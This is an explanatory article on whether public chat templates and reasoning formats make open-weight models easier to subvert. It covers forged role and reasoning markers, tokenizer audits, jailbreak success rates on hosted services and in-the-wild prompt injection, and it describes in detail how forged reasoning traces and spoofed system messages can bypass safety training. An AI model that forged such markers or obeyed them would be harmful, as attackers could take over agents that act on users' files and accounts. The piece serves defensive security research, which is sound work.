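# Does public knowledge of reasoning formats make open-weight models easier to subvert?

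## How language models mark roles and reasoning

A large language model reads text as tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number, and predicts which token comes next. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and chat template anyone can download. The chat template is the set of rules that turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. It contains role markers, strings that show where a message begins or ends and who wrote it. In models that reason before they answer, some of these are reasoning markers, which open and close the model's reasoning. Since the markers are public, an outsider can copy them to try to pass off text as an instruction from the model's operator or as reasoning the model has already done. Security researchers disagree about how much knowing the format helps the outsider. It is also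 unsettled whether developers would make a model safer by hiding or randomizing the format.

A model needs markers because everything it reads arrives in one stream. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts open-weight models, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, but its developer has trained it further on data laid out as messages. The layouts differ even between the two chat models that the guide compares, both built on Mistral-7B. One puts a pair of bracketed tags around each user message, and the other puts a label with the speaker's role before every message. These models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, so the template ships with the weights. OpenAI similarly warns, on the download page of its formatting library, that its open-weight models will not work correctly without their format. A developer who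 wants people to use a model therefore has to tell them how to lay out its input.

### One conversation as a token sequence

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a small example of such a layout, for the two open-weight reasoning models the company released in August 2025. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and software places two messages before the question. The first is a system message with the model's name, the date, a setting for low reasoning effort and a list of permitted "channels". The second is a developer message, from whoever built the application, which asks for a friendly tone and describes a function for looking up the current weather. Each message consists of a start marker, the name of the role, a marker that separates this header from the content, the content, and an end marker. The role name is an ordinary word, and only the markers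 are special. After the question, the software adds another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model then begins writing.

The model's output joins the same sequence. In OpenAI's example, the model opens the channel named analysis, which holds reasoning, and writes one short sentence saying that it needs the weather function. It then closes that message and opens another, addressed to the function, which contains the city's name as structured data and ends with a marker that signals a call. Software outside the model runs the function and appends the result, such as fog and 15 degrees, as a tool message with a header that names the tool. The model reasons again if necessary, then opens the channel named final and writes its answer. The user sees one sentence about fog, but the sequence the model has processed contains at least seven messages.

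Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a documentation page for the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a simpler format made up of a start marker, a role, content and an end marker. For the later Qwen3 models, Qwen adds a pair of markers around the reasoning and treats tool results as user messages with their own markers. A web page that a Qwen3 agent fetches therefore appears in the same kind of message as the user's requests.

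Reasoning is plain text. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, points out that the gpt-oss models write their reasoning in the same text as their answers, and that a separate program routes the reasoning elsewhere when it detects the marker for the analysis channel. Either the model or the software running it can supply the reasoning markers. With gpt-oss, the model's output determines whether a stretch of reasoning begins. With DwarfStar, software for DeepSeek's models, the program writes the opening marker when the operator has turned reasoning on and the closing marker when it is off. A sample in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows a Qwen3 template that inserts an empty pair of reasoning markers, after which the model goes straight to its answer.

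### What an outsider can know about the format

An outsider may know the reserved identifiers, what the markers look like, or the reasoning style, and each can be useful on its own.

A reserved identifier is the token number that the tokenizer sets aside for a role marker. *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, lists Qwen's numbers as 151644 for the start of a message, 151645 for its end, and 151667 and 151668 for the start and end of reasoning. During training for conversation, the message markers' numbers appear at every genuine boundary between messages, and the model learns from them where one speaker stops and the next begins.

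People see the same marker as a string of characters, but that string is not always encoded as the marker's identifier. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Qwen3's start marker, which is twelve characters long. A tokenizer can encode those characters as one reserved identifier or as six ordinary tokens, the kind that make up all other text. Both encodings decode to exactly the same characters, so they look identical in a log file. A lookalike marker is text that resembles a role marker but reaches the model as ordinary tokens. It can be the marker's exact string or a near copy.

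The server's tokenizer settings, not the sender, determine which encoding the model receives. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended design, in which only the chat template can insert reserved identifiers and a marker typed by a user is split into ordinary tokens. But Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 chat tokenizers and found that all of them, by default, turn a marker inside a message into the reserved identifier. Willison (2024) had already described the danger in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, citing AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

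Reasoning style is harder to locate because no file in the release contains it. The term refers to the wording and sentence structure typical of a model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working toward an answer. The trace in the San Francisco example drops its subject, as people often do in quick notes. In another weather example, on the public discussion page of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, the trace restates the user's request and then states what "we" need to do. Ronacher remarks that such text "sounds really funny". Someone who has read a few dozen traces could probably recognize another by its style.

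An open-weight release publishes the identifiers and the appearance in the tokenizer's files, and the template shows how they fit together. Outsiders read these files closely. Users on the gpt-oss discussion page compared the template with OpenAI's written guide and reported several mismatches, and an OpenAI developer confirmed that the guide gave the wrong end marker for earlier answers in a conversation. Learning the style takes slightly more work, since an outsider has to run the model and read what it writes between the reasoning markers, but a handful of samples may be enough. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave another language model a few examples of a target's reasoning patterns and had it write new traces in the same style. Developers of closed models usually withhold the raw traces, which makes sampling harder, though Ronacher took up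 the subject after a paper showed how to extract them.

Knowing that Qwen's start marker is token number 151644 is of little use to an attacker who can only send text. That attacker needs to know which string the tokenizer maps to the number and whether the server allows the conversion. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses the text of one message or one retrieved document, cannot supply token numbers, and knows the full template because the model is open-weight. If the server splits the forged marker into ordinary tokens, the attacker can still make use of the marker's appearance. If a filter deletes the string, the attacker can still imitate the style.

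### Why roles carry different authority

A language model should treat the same sentence differently depending on who wrote it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer funds, which is routine from a manager but could be catastrophic from a stranger. Edelman and colleagues recount that developers taught early chat models to follow instructions but not how to choose which ones to follow. Developers responded with the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles that the model learns to apply when messages conflict. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks system highest, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the models to follow the higher-ranked one. Hosting companies needed this because they may let customers write developer messages but still want their own system message to prevail.

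The model learns the ranking from examples and applies it imperfectly, and no separate program enforces it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message forbids a certain phrase unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to get the model to say it anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini.

OpenAI ranks the assistant below the user in this order, so formally a model's reasoning trace cannot overrule anybody. But OpenAI trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good results, to work through problems in a trace before answering, and the trace only helps if the answer builds on it. A model that distrusted its own conclusions as much as it should distrust a web page would gain little from reasoning. According to Ye and colleagues, a reasoning marker means that the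 text is the model's own and that the model should act on its conclusions, and a tool marker means that the text is outside content that the model should use but never obey.

Safety training gives attackers more reason to target the trace. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Much of the decision to refuse can then happen in the trace. An attacker who supplied a finished trace ending in a decision to comply would bypass that step if the model treated the text as its own reasoning. This error is an example of what Ye and colleagues call role confusion, in which a model attributes text to the wrong role.

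### Who would forge a message, and how researchers count success

People who run the weights on their own machines do not need forgery. Hugging Face's software lets them write the beginning of the model's answer, or of its reasoning, and have the model continue. This is an ordinary feature, and the guide recommends it for getting answers in a fixed layout. They can also retrain the model. The gpt-oss model card acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) until it no longer refuses, and that OpenAI could not then revoke their access. OpenAI itself trained a version by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and says this technique can be highly effective. A secret format would not protect against such people, because they need the format to run the model at all and can change the model's behavior directly.

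Users of a hosted model usually control only the text inside the user message, because the service runs the model on its own servers and applies the template. A user whose request the model refuses might therefore try to write text that passes for a system message or for reasoning. If the service runs an open-weight model, that user can look up the model's format.

A third party attacks the model indirectly, by putting text on a web page or in an email and waiting for an agent, a model that calls tools on somebody's behalf, to read it. Zhan and colleagues study an attacker who controls the content of one tool result but has no access to the system message, the user's task or the server's settings. The victim is usually the user, whose files and accounts the agent can access. The attacker can first download an open-weight model, test forgeries on it in private and then try them on somebody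 else's agent. The public format is therefore mainly a concern for services and agents run by someone other than the attacker.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model should only read as data, such as an email containing an instruction to wire money to a stranger. Ye and colleagues also count a user who impersonates the system message as a prompt injector, while Edelman and colleagues call the version with outside documents "indirect". A forgery is text from an outsider made to look as if it came from a more trusted role. It can serve either attack, but neither requires it, since many jailbreaks consist of a made-up story and an injected command can be a plain sentence with no markers around it. An experiment that measures how much the format helps an attacker therefore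 has to run the same attack with and without the forged parts.

Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Percentages from different papers are hard to compare because the goals differ a good deal. Zhan and colleagues count a success when the model's next output calls a tool that the attacker named. Yang and colleagues require only that a particular string appear in the output. In one test by Ye and colleagues, the agent had to upload a file of secrets to a remote server.

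The success rate of injections alone can also mislead, because a model may decline a task no matter who asks. Edelman and colleagues corrected for this on office tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, by sending the same malicious requests once as injections in tool output and once as user messages. GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the requests when they were injected and 49.8% when they came from the user, so it was only slightly less likely to carry out an injected request.

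## What security theory predicts about secret formats

The standard view among cryptographers is that a defense should not depend on hiding how it works. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry by Petitcolas, gives the modern rule that a cipher's security should depend only on the choice of key, and that its designers should assume the public knows everything else.

August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements for military ciphers in an 1883 article. He thought that many clever schemes would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short time, but that an army whose commanders write to each other for years needs more. One requirement was that the system must not need secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. Another was that the correspondents could remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked.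 By secrecy he meant keeping the physical parts of the system secret, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. An army has to hand these out to many people, and the enemy might capture a copy in any battle. He therefore wanted to replace the code dictionary then in use with a method that military schools could teach openly.

A chat template resembles the code dictionary more than the key, since every server that runs the model needs a copy.

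Computer scientists took up the same idea as the principle of open design. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a design, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check it for themselves. They also considered it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, and open-weight models are very widely distributed.

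### The case for secrecy as an extra layer

Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that some of their colleagues disagreed, especially those who worked on military security. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the footnote in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university course. The critics accepted that a mechanism should not rely on attackers' ignorance, but they would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy can make a break-in harder and, in particular, raise the risk of detection. An attacker who can rehearse on a private copy avoids leaving the traces that experiments on a live system would leave.

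*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) grants that if a developer builds in every good security measure and only then hides the design, attackers may find flaws more slowly because they first have to work out what they are attacking. But it objects that, over decades of experience, opacity has tended to undermine the robustness of systems indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look at the design again.

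So the theory does not rule out that a hidden format helps. If a service's operator has retrained its model on a private template, secrecy could slow attackers down and force them to test on the service, where the operator can log their attempts. Under the theory, though, the operator should not rely on that secrecy.

### When a secret counts as a key

A key is a secret that is hard to guess, easy to change and different in each deployment, so that one leak does not expose everyone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses of machine-learning models, adds that someone who can query the system must not be able to learn anything about the secret.

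*Sitatapatra* (2019), a defense for image-recognition networks, shows why the key should differ between deployments. It builds a different key into each network. An attacker with access to one network can construct images that fool it by studying its inputs and outputs, but those images don't work on a network with another key. A camera vendor could give each bank its own key, so an attack developed against one bank would not work against another.

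A hidden chat template would do badly on all of these tests. Many models use the same start and end markers, so an attacker would start with good guesses. Changing the markers is expensive because the developer would have to retrain the model. Everyone who runs the model uses the same template, so a single leak exposes every service. Reasoning style fails the tests even more clearly, because each trace a user reads reveals part of it and the developer can change it only by further training.

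A new random marker that the server generates for each request is much more secure. An attacker may know that the marker exists and how long it is without knowing its value. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* considers this kind of randomness consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the distribution is public. The marker could still leak, and *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts one from a model's response and reuses it later. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the old remedy of letting each password work only once, in case a bystander sees it.

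### The value of format knowledge

How much a secret format protects a model depends on what attackers can do without it. The value of format knowledge can be written as

V = K − U

where K is the success rate of the best attack by someone who knows the format, and U is the success rate of the best attack by someone who does not. Both attackers must have the same goal, the same number of attempts and the same access to the server. V cannot be negative, because an attacker who knows the format is free to ignore it.

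U is harder to measure. An experimenter who compares correct markers with no markers will overestimate V if an attacker who does not know the format could have done better with another model's template, lookalike markers or plain persuasion. A small V also does not mean that a model is safe, because V is zero whether both attackers always fail or both always succeed.

Suppose an attacker knows that a service runs one of five open-weight models, but not which. Suppose also, hypothetically, that a forgery succeeds 80% of the time in the target's native template and 20% of the time in a foreign one, and that no other attack does better. With a single attempt and a random choice of template, U is 1/5 × 80% + 4/5 × 20%, or 32%, and V is 80% − 32%, or 48 percentage points. With five attempts, the attacker can try each template once. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least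 one succeeds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 92%. An attacker who knew the right template and used it five times would almost always succeed, so V falls to about 8 points. It would fall further if the attacker could mix several templates in one document, or could tell the model's family from its answers.

If an attacker has one attempt and must guess among k equally likely templates, keeping the format secret lowers the attacker's success rate by V = (1 − 1/k)(p − q), where p is the success rate with the native template and q is the rate with a foreign one. Adding candidate templates can bring V closer to p − q but not above it. If foreign templates work as well as the native one, V is zero for any k.

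A random marker can be much harder to guess. Saltzer and Schroeder calculate the work factor, the effort needed to get around a mechanism, for a password of four letters. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which might be enough against a person typing at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in less than half a second. A marker of 64 random bits has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a million guesses would succeed with probability 10⁶ / 2⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10¹⁴. The same computer would need about 292,000 years on average to find a marker that never changed. If the server draws a new marker for each request, failed guesses don't narrow the search.

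### Exact matches and resemblance

That calculation assumes that a wrong guess is useless, which is true for a parser, an ordinary program that splits its input wherever it finds an exact string. A parser treats a forged marker with 63 of its 64 bits right like any other text.

A language model converts tokens into lists of numbers and combines them using learned weights instead of making such a comparison, so a near copy of a marker may affect it almost as much as the marker itself. Yang and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models by placing the same injected instruction behind different delimiters. The attack succeeded 62.5% of the time with no delimiter and 93.0% of the time with misspelled copies of the model's own markers. They had checked that these copies did not produce any reserved identifier, so the models were evidently responding to text that looked like a boundary.

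This result shows that an attacker need not get the marker exactly right. It does not show that an attacker who doesn't know the real markers would do as well, because Yang and colleagues made their lookalikes by altering the target's real markers. If, hypothetically, one in a hundred plausible marker-like strings were close enough to fool a model, 100 independent guesses would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This calculation does not depend on the length of the real marker. Saltzer and Schroeder had a similar worry about work factors in general: when systematic guessing is hopeless, attackers look for an indirect route, and the effort it requires is very hard to estimate.

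A fresh random marker could still protect a model that had learned to trust only the current marker and ignore anything else that looks like a boundary. But the defender has to test whether the model does this, because it can't be inferred from the number of possible markers.

### Markers that text cannot produce

Security can rest on unforgeability instead of secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder write that when a computer cannot control who is at the other end of a line, its security must rest on "either the secrecy or the unforgeability" of the user's identification. A password relies on secrecy. They also define a capability, an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use some object. A program cannot make such a ticket even if it has the ticket's exact format.

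Reserved identifiers can work in the same way. Yang and colleagues state the condition formally. Let C be the set of reserved identifiers that the chat template uses, and let E(t) be the tokens that the encoder produces from a text t. The markers are unforgeable if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can write.

Message content must never encode to a reserved identifier. The tokenizers that Yang and colleagues audited break this condition by default, because they use the same encoder for message content and for the template, which has to produce reserved identifiers.

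The word "every" makes the condition hard to meet. Saltzer and Schroeder call security a negative requirement because a defender has to show that something cannot happen, and trying a list of suspicious strings cannot fully show that. A stronger approach is to give message content an encoder that cannot turn any string into a reserved identifier, which is the idea behind the nameless tokenization that Yang and colleagues propose. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every member of C, so for the identifiers themselves, V is zero by construction as long as attackers can send only text. Meeting the condition does not stop a model from obeying text that only looks like a reserved identifier.

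### What a two-layer transformer could do

If the server keeps reserved identifiers out of message content, the model has everything it needs to distinguish a real boundary from a forged one. Edelman and colleagues prove that a very small network could do this by constructing a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with two layers and one attention head in each. An attention head collects information from earlier positions in the sequence, giving more weight to positions with higher scores.

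In this setting, the attacker can change the content of a user or tool message and insert fake start markers, but not real ones. As the model writes its reply, it has to identify who sent the preceding message.

The first layer looks one token back. It records at each position whether a real or a fake start marker comes immediately before, so the word "user" in a genuine header gets a different record from the same word in the middle of a web page. The second layer then searches for the latest role word that follows a start marker. For the structural rules, the score it gives to position j is

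κj + β(n + r + ηf)

Here n is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", r is close to 1 if a real start marker comes just before it, and f is close to 1 if a fake one does. The term κj favors recent positions, but β is large enough that recency cannot make up for a missing start marker. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much a fake marker counts.

Suppose a tool returns a web page that contains a fake start marker, the word "user" and a malicious request. With η = 0, the genuine "tool" header scores about 2β and the forged "user" header only about β, so the network correctly attributes the page to the tool. With η = 1, both score about 2β, and the network follows the forged header because it comes later. Edelman and colleagues prove that the η = 0 network, which differs from the η = 1 network in a single number, attributes text correctly in every conversation up to a fixed maximum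 length, whatever the attacker puts in the content.

Training may not find the right value of η. In a conversation without fake markers, f is zero everywhere, so η has no effect on what the network computes. Both versions then make identical predictions, and training does not favor either. Adding attacks that only imitate a user's wording does not help, because these contain no fake markers either. They train the network to rely on structure instead of content, but they don't determine which structure it uses.

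Edelman and colleagues also trained small two-layer models in three stages. The first used conversations of which 90% had no separators and 10% had separators made of ordinary tokens, as a stand-in for the mixed text on which developers first train language models. The second used conversations with real markers, and the third used attacks that imitated the user's content. Before the third stage, imitated content fooled the models but fake structure alone did not. Afterward the reverse was true, and attacks that combined the two worked at both points. The proof explains how a model can handle ordinary conversations almost perfectly and still accept a forged header. It does not establish that training always ends this way, and a developer can include fake markers in the training data.

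### What experiments should find

If secrecy matters, forgeries that use a model's native markers should succeed clearly more often than the best forgeries an attacker can make without knowing those markers, including ones that use foreign templates or generic lookalikes. Imitations of the model's own reasoning traces should also succeed more often than generic text that sounds like reasoning. Models with hidden formats should resist outsiders better than open-weight models with comparable safety training, and lose that advantage once the format leaks. A fresh random marker should reduce forgeries' success rate to that of a plain injected instruction, even against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense.

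If models respond mainly to a general resemblance to their own format, these gaps should be small. Templates from other models would work nearly as well as the model's own, forgeries that attackers developed on open models would also work on closed ones, and randomizing the marker would achieve little unless the developer also trained the model to ignore imitations.

The reserved identifier could also matter a great deal even if keeping it secret hardly matters. A forgery that reaches the model as a real identifier might succeed far more often than a lookalike, but a server can prevent this by using an encoder that never produces the identifier from message content. That defense works even if everyone knows the number. To separate the effect of the identifier from the effect of secrecy, an experimenter has to give attackers the full template and vary only whether their text can become a reserved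 identifier.

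## Audits of released tokenizers and tests of hosted models

Yang and colleagues' September 2026 audit measured how often released tokenizers turn a typed role marker into its reserved identifier. They started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would load only by running code from the repository, which left 256.

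For each model, the auditors ran sample conversations through the chat template and recorded which reserved identifiers it produced. They then placed the matching strings in a user message: alone, inside a sentence, repeated, between line breaks, and in alternative Unicode forms. The bar for counting a tokenizer as forgeable was low. A tokenizer qualified if any of these strings produced even one of the recorded identifiers, such as the one that ends a tool call.

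Every tokenizer failed, and all but one also failed when Yang and colleagues used the library function that applies the chat template, which is how servers normally prepare a conversation. Willison suggested in 2024 that this function should handle the problem, but said he would like to see that confirmed.

Text must closely match a marker to be converted into a reserved identifier. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 altered markers, with changes such as different capitalization or invisible characters, and 27.3% of them put a reserved identifier into the model's input. An attacker who wants the identifier itself therefore benefits from knowing the exact string.

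### Why the protective setting misses tool and reasoning markers

The usual advice to operators is to turn on split_special_tokens, a setting that breaks markers inside a message into ordinary tokens. Hugging Face added it to its library in August 2023. Yang and colleagues repeated every test with the setting on, and 145 of the 256 tokenizers (56.6%) still failed.

The cause is a missing label in the tokenizer's files. A tokenizer keeps a table of added tokens and looks for them in the text before it splits up the rest. The publisher can label each entry as special, and the setting affects only entries with that label. The tokenizer still converts any other entry to its reserved identifier. In 56.2% of the repositories, at least one marker that the chat template uses lacked the label. The markers most often converted despite the setting were those that open and close tool calls, tool results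 and reasoning.

Publishers probably leave these markers unlabeled because software commonly removes special tokens from a model's output before passing it on, and an application has to see where a tool call begins to run it. This is a problem for agents, which depend on these markers. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, uses eight reserved identifiers in its template, and the setting leaves six of them open to forgery.

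Families of models differ widely:

| Family | Repositories | Forgeable by default | Forgeable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 100% | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 100% | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 100% | 50.8% |

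These figures reflect how publishers filled in their tables and don't measure how well the models resist an attack. The smaller gpt-oss model uses seven reserved identifiers, and all of them have the label. Its format has no dedicated reasoning marker that OpenAI could have left unlabeled, because a reasoning message opens with a general channel marker followed by the ordinary word "analysis".

The zeros for Meta, Google and OpenAI also hold only if the operator turns the setting on. In *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) put the share of open-source models that use this protection at about 0% and said that serving software will not start with it enabled. Yang and colleagues' remedy, nameless tokenization, avoids the labels.

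The audit examined tokenizer files, but a company that hosts one of these models can clean up messages before they reach the tokenizer. How often a forged marker gets through in practice therefore depends on the hosting service.

### Whether hosted services let markers through

In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested Poe, a site that offers many companies' models, and HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat service. On each, they sent Llama-3.1-8B a harmless request containing a marker and concluded from the reply that the service had not removed it. This rules out a filter that deletes markers, but it is weaker evidence that the marker arrived as a reserved identifier, because a marker split into ordinary tokens would also have survived.

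They then tried to jailbreak five open-weight models on the two services, using 440 requests that a model might be expected to refuse, spread over 44 topics. The forged markers made part of the user's message look like an answer the model had already begun. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran two known jailbreaks that use no markers. One rewrites the request to be more persuasive, and the other puts it inside a prompt found by automated search. They also tested each of these jailbreaks with the forged markers added. The table gives the attack success rates, with the better of the two known jailbreaks in the fourth column and the best of the three attacks that used markers in the last.

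| Model and service | Plain request | Forged markers alone | Best without markers | Best with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, Poe | 13.6% | 94.1% | 54.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, Poe | 21.4% | 50.7% | 63.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Poe | 14.3% | 47.5% | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Phi-4, Poe | 21.4% | 39.8% | 43.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, HuggingChat | 38.2% | 71.8% | 57.0% | 80.2% |

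On their own, the forged markers outperformed both known jailbreaks on the two Llama models but did worse than at least one of them on the other three models. However, an attacker who knows the format can combine methods, and the best attack with markers outperformed the best one without them by 7 to 40 percentage points.

Those gaps are a first rough estimate of how much knowing the format helps an attacker against real services. They are probably too high in one respect, because nobody tried combining the known jailbreaks with another model's markers, which an attacker could have done without knowing the target's format. Scoring errors may have lowered them, though. Another language model judged the answers, and when Zhu and colleagues checked 25 supposed successes for each method by hand, they rejected 10 for persuasive rewriting but only 4 for forged markers.

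The percentages are also a poor measure of harm. The models complied with 14% to 38% of the 440 requests when asked plainly, and one of the requests was to draft a lease for a house in New Jersey. Forged markers had the clearest advantage over other methods on topics that included legal advice and false advertising.

Zhu and colleagues report similar success with two closed models, 55.5% for GPT-4.1 and 59.1% for Claude Opus 4, without forging markers. The developers' programming interfaces let customers label a message as the assistant's, and the service then adds the real markers. Zhu and colleagues say their attack does not work on chatbots built on closed models, whose markers outsiders don't know. They accept that secrecy can reduce the threat but consider relying on it poor practice.

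In *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) likewise found that forged template material worked on the gpt-oss models both locally and through hosted endpoints.

The clearest evidence that typed text can become a reserved identifier on other people's servers comes from crashes. Some models accept images and video, and their formats include placeholders that mark where each one belongs. Ding and colleagues typed these placeholders into ordinary text messages without attaching anything. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the software counted the placeholder's identifiers, looked for a video that did not exist, and crashed. The software could have counted those identifiers only if the tokenizer had converted the typed string into them.

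Ding and colleagues also produced failures in other serving software, including Ollama and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, and on cloud platforms such as Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. The inputs that caused these failures pass through the same kind of lookup as role markers, though they are not role markers themselves. They also built an automated tool to look for ways to read or change other users' conversations, and it found none.

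### How soon researchers reported weaknesses in gpt-oss

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it launched a public contest at the same time, with a $500,000 prize fund, to find flaws in the smaller model. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) set a deadline of August 26 and allowed any method that did not retrain the model or alter its weights. Entrants could study the weights, tokenizer and template as closely as they liked.

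OpenAI's red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss produced attacks on both the format and the reasoning. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a machine-learning center in Munich, reports that Chen and colleagues placed in the top 20 of more than 600 with their work on reasoning-based safeguards. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a participant's account, describes an entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. that added invented reasoning about a made-up policy to the user's message. Given the deadline, both teams had working attacks within three weeks of the release.

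Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, spent only about 15 hours on the smaller gpt-oss model. They found it "exceptionally robust" to attackers without access to its internals, yet their attack, which surrounded imitation reasoning with the model's markers, succeeded about 85% of the time when they retried with different wordings. That figure counts harmful information presented as educational as a success, which is a relaxed definition. They had designed the attack by reading the model's reasoning, which kept referring to its "policy", and they warned that visible reasoning can guide future attackers. They also thought a service could stop most such attacks by removing special tokens and flagging extreme repetition.

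The contest shows that skilled people find format weaknesses quickly when the format is public and the prizes are large. It had no closed model for comparison, so it can't show how much longer they would have needed without the template. ndurner mentions that the entry with the invented policy also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

### Attacks outside research

A search found no documented incidents of a real attacker using forged role markers. The injected instructions found on the open web are mostly in plain language. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025, and added results from two services that scan the internet. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. Of these instructions, 95% came from 54 templates, and 99% directly told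 the model to drop its task and do something else. The most common one asked for random numbers.

Many of these site owners seem to want to annoy bots, identify them, or keep them from using the site's content, rather than take over an agent. Khodayari and colleagues tested the instructions on 13 models. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

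The survey could easily have missed forged markers. To search so many pages, Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases, most of them variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions, and checked the matches by hand. The search would not have found a page that used forged markers but none of those phrases. A web survey would also miss forged markers in private chats or emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers a smaller collection by the security company Forcepoint, in which the common triggers were also plain phrases.

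So attackers either don't use the published format or use it in places nobody has checked. Plain instructions are easy to write and work on any model, but a forged marker is useful mainly against one model family, and a website owner rarely knows which model will read the page.

### What vendors have fixed

Ding and colleagues reported the crashes to vendors in July and August 2025. By the time of their talk, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the vLLM project had fixed them. The developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's serving software had not responded. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, said the problem was not a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as a user disrupting only their own session.

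Public advisories on the vLLM flaw followed in May 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as affected and rates the flaw medium severity. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) rates it high because a stranger can crash a server remotely. The flaw is in how vLLM handles image and video placeholders. Fixing it prevents the crash but does not by itself stop a typed role marker from becoming a reserved identifier.

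Model publishers could close the gap in the tokenizers they release, but the September audit found none that had done so by default.

A more general change came from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. By February 2026, its documentation described a new template engine that can label every piece of text by origin, which distinguishes a marker typed by a user from one written by the template. A developer has to turn the labeling on, and the program that prepares the model's input has to act on the labels. When an operation such as a join merges a user's text with the template's, the result loses the label. Some templates also build a marker from the role name supplied with each message, and those markers stop working because the engine treats them as user input.

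## Experiments that vary the role markers

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) sent six open-weight models the same injected instructions with the right role markers, with the wrong ones and with none. The models were a large Qwen3 model, the larger gpt-oss model, Llama-4-Maverick, Z.AI's GLM-4.5, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and xAI's Grok-2.

Chang and colleagues used two benchmarks. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases. In each one, a tool result contains the attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if the model then calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs whole tasks, and the attack succeeds only if the agent completes everything the attacker asked for. They took 389 AgentDojo cases from banking, travel booking and the workplace chat program Slack.

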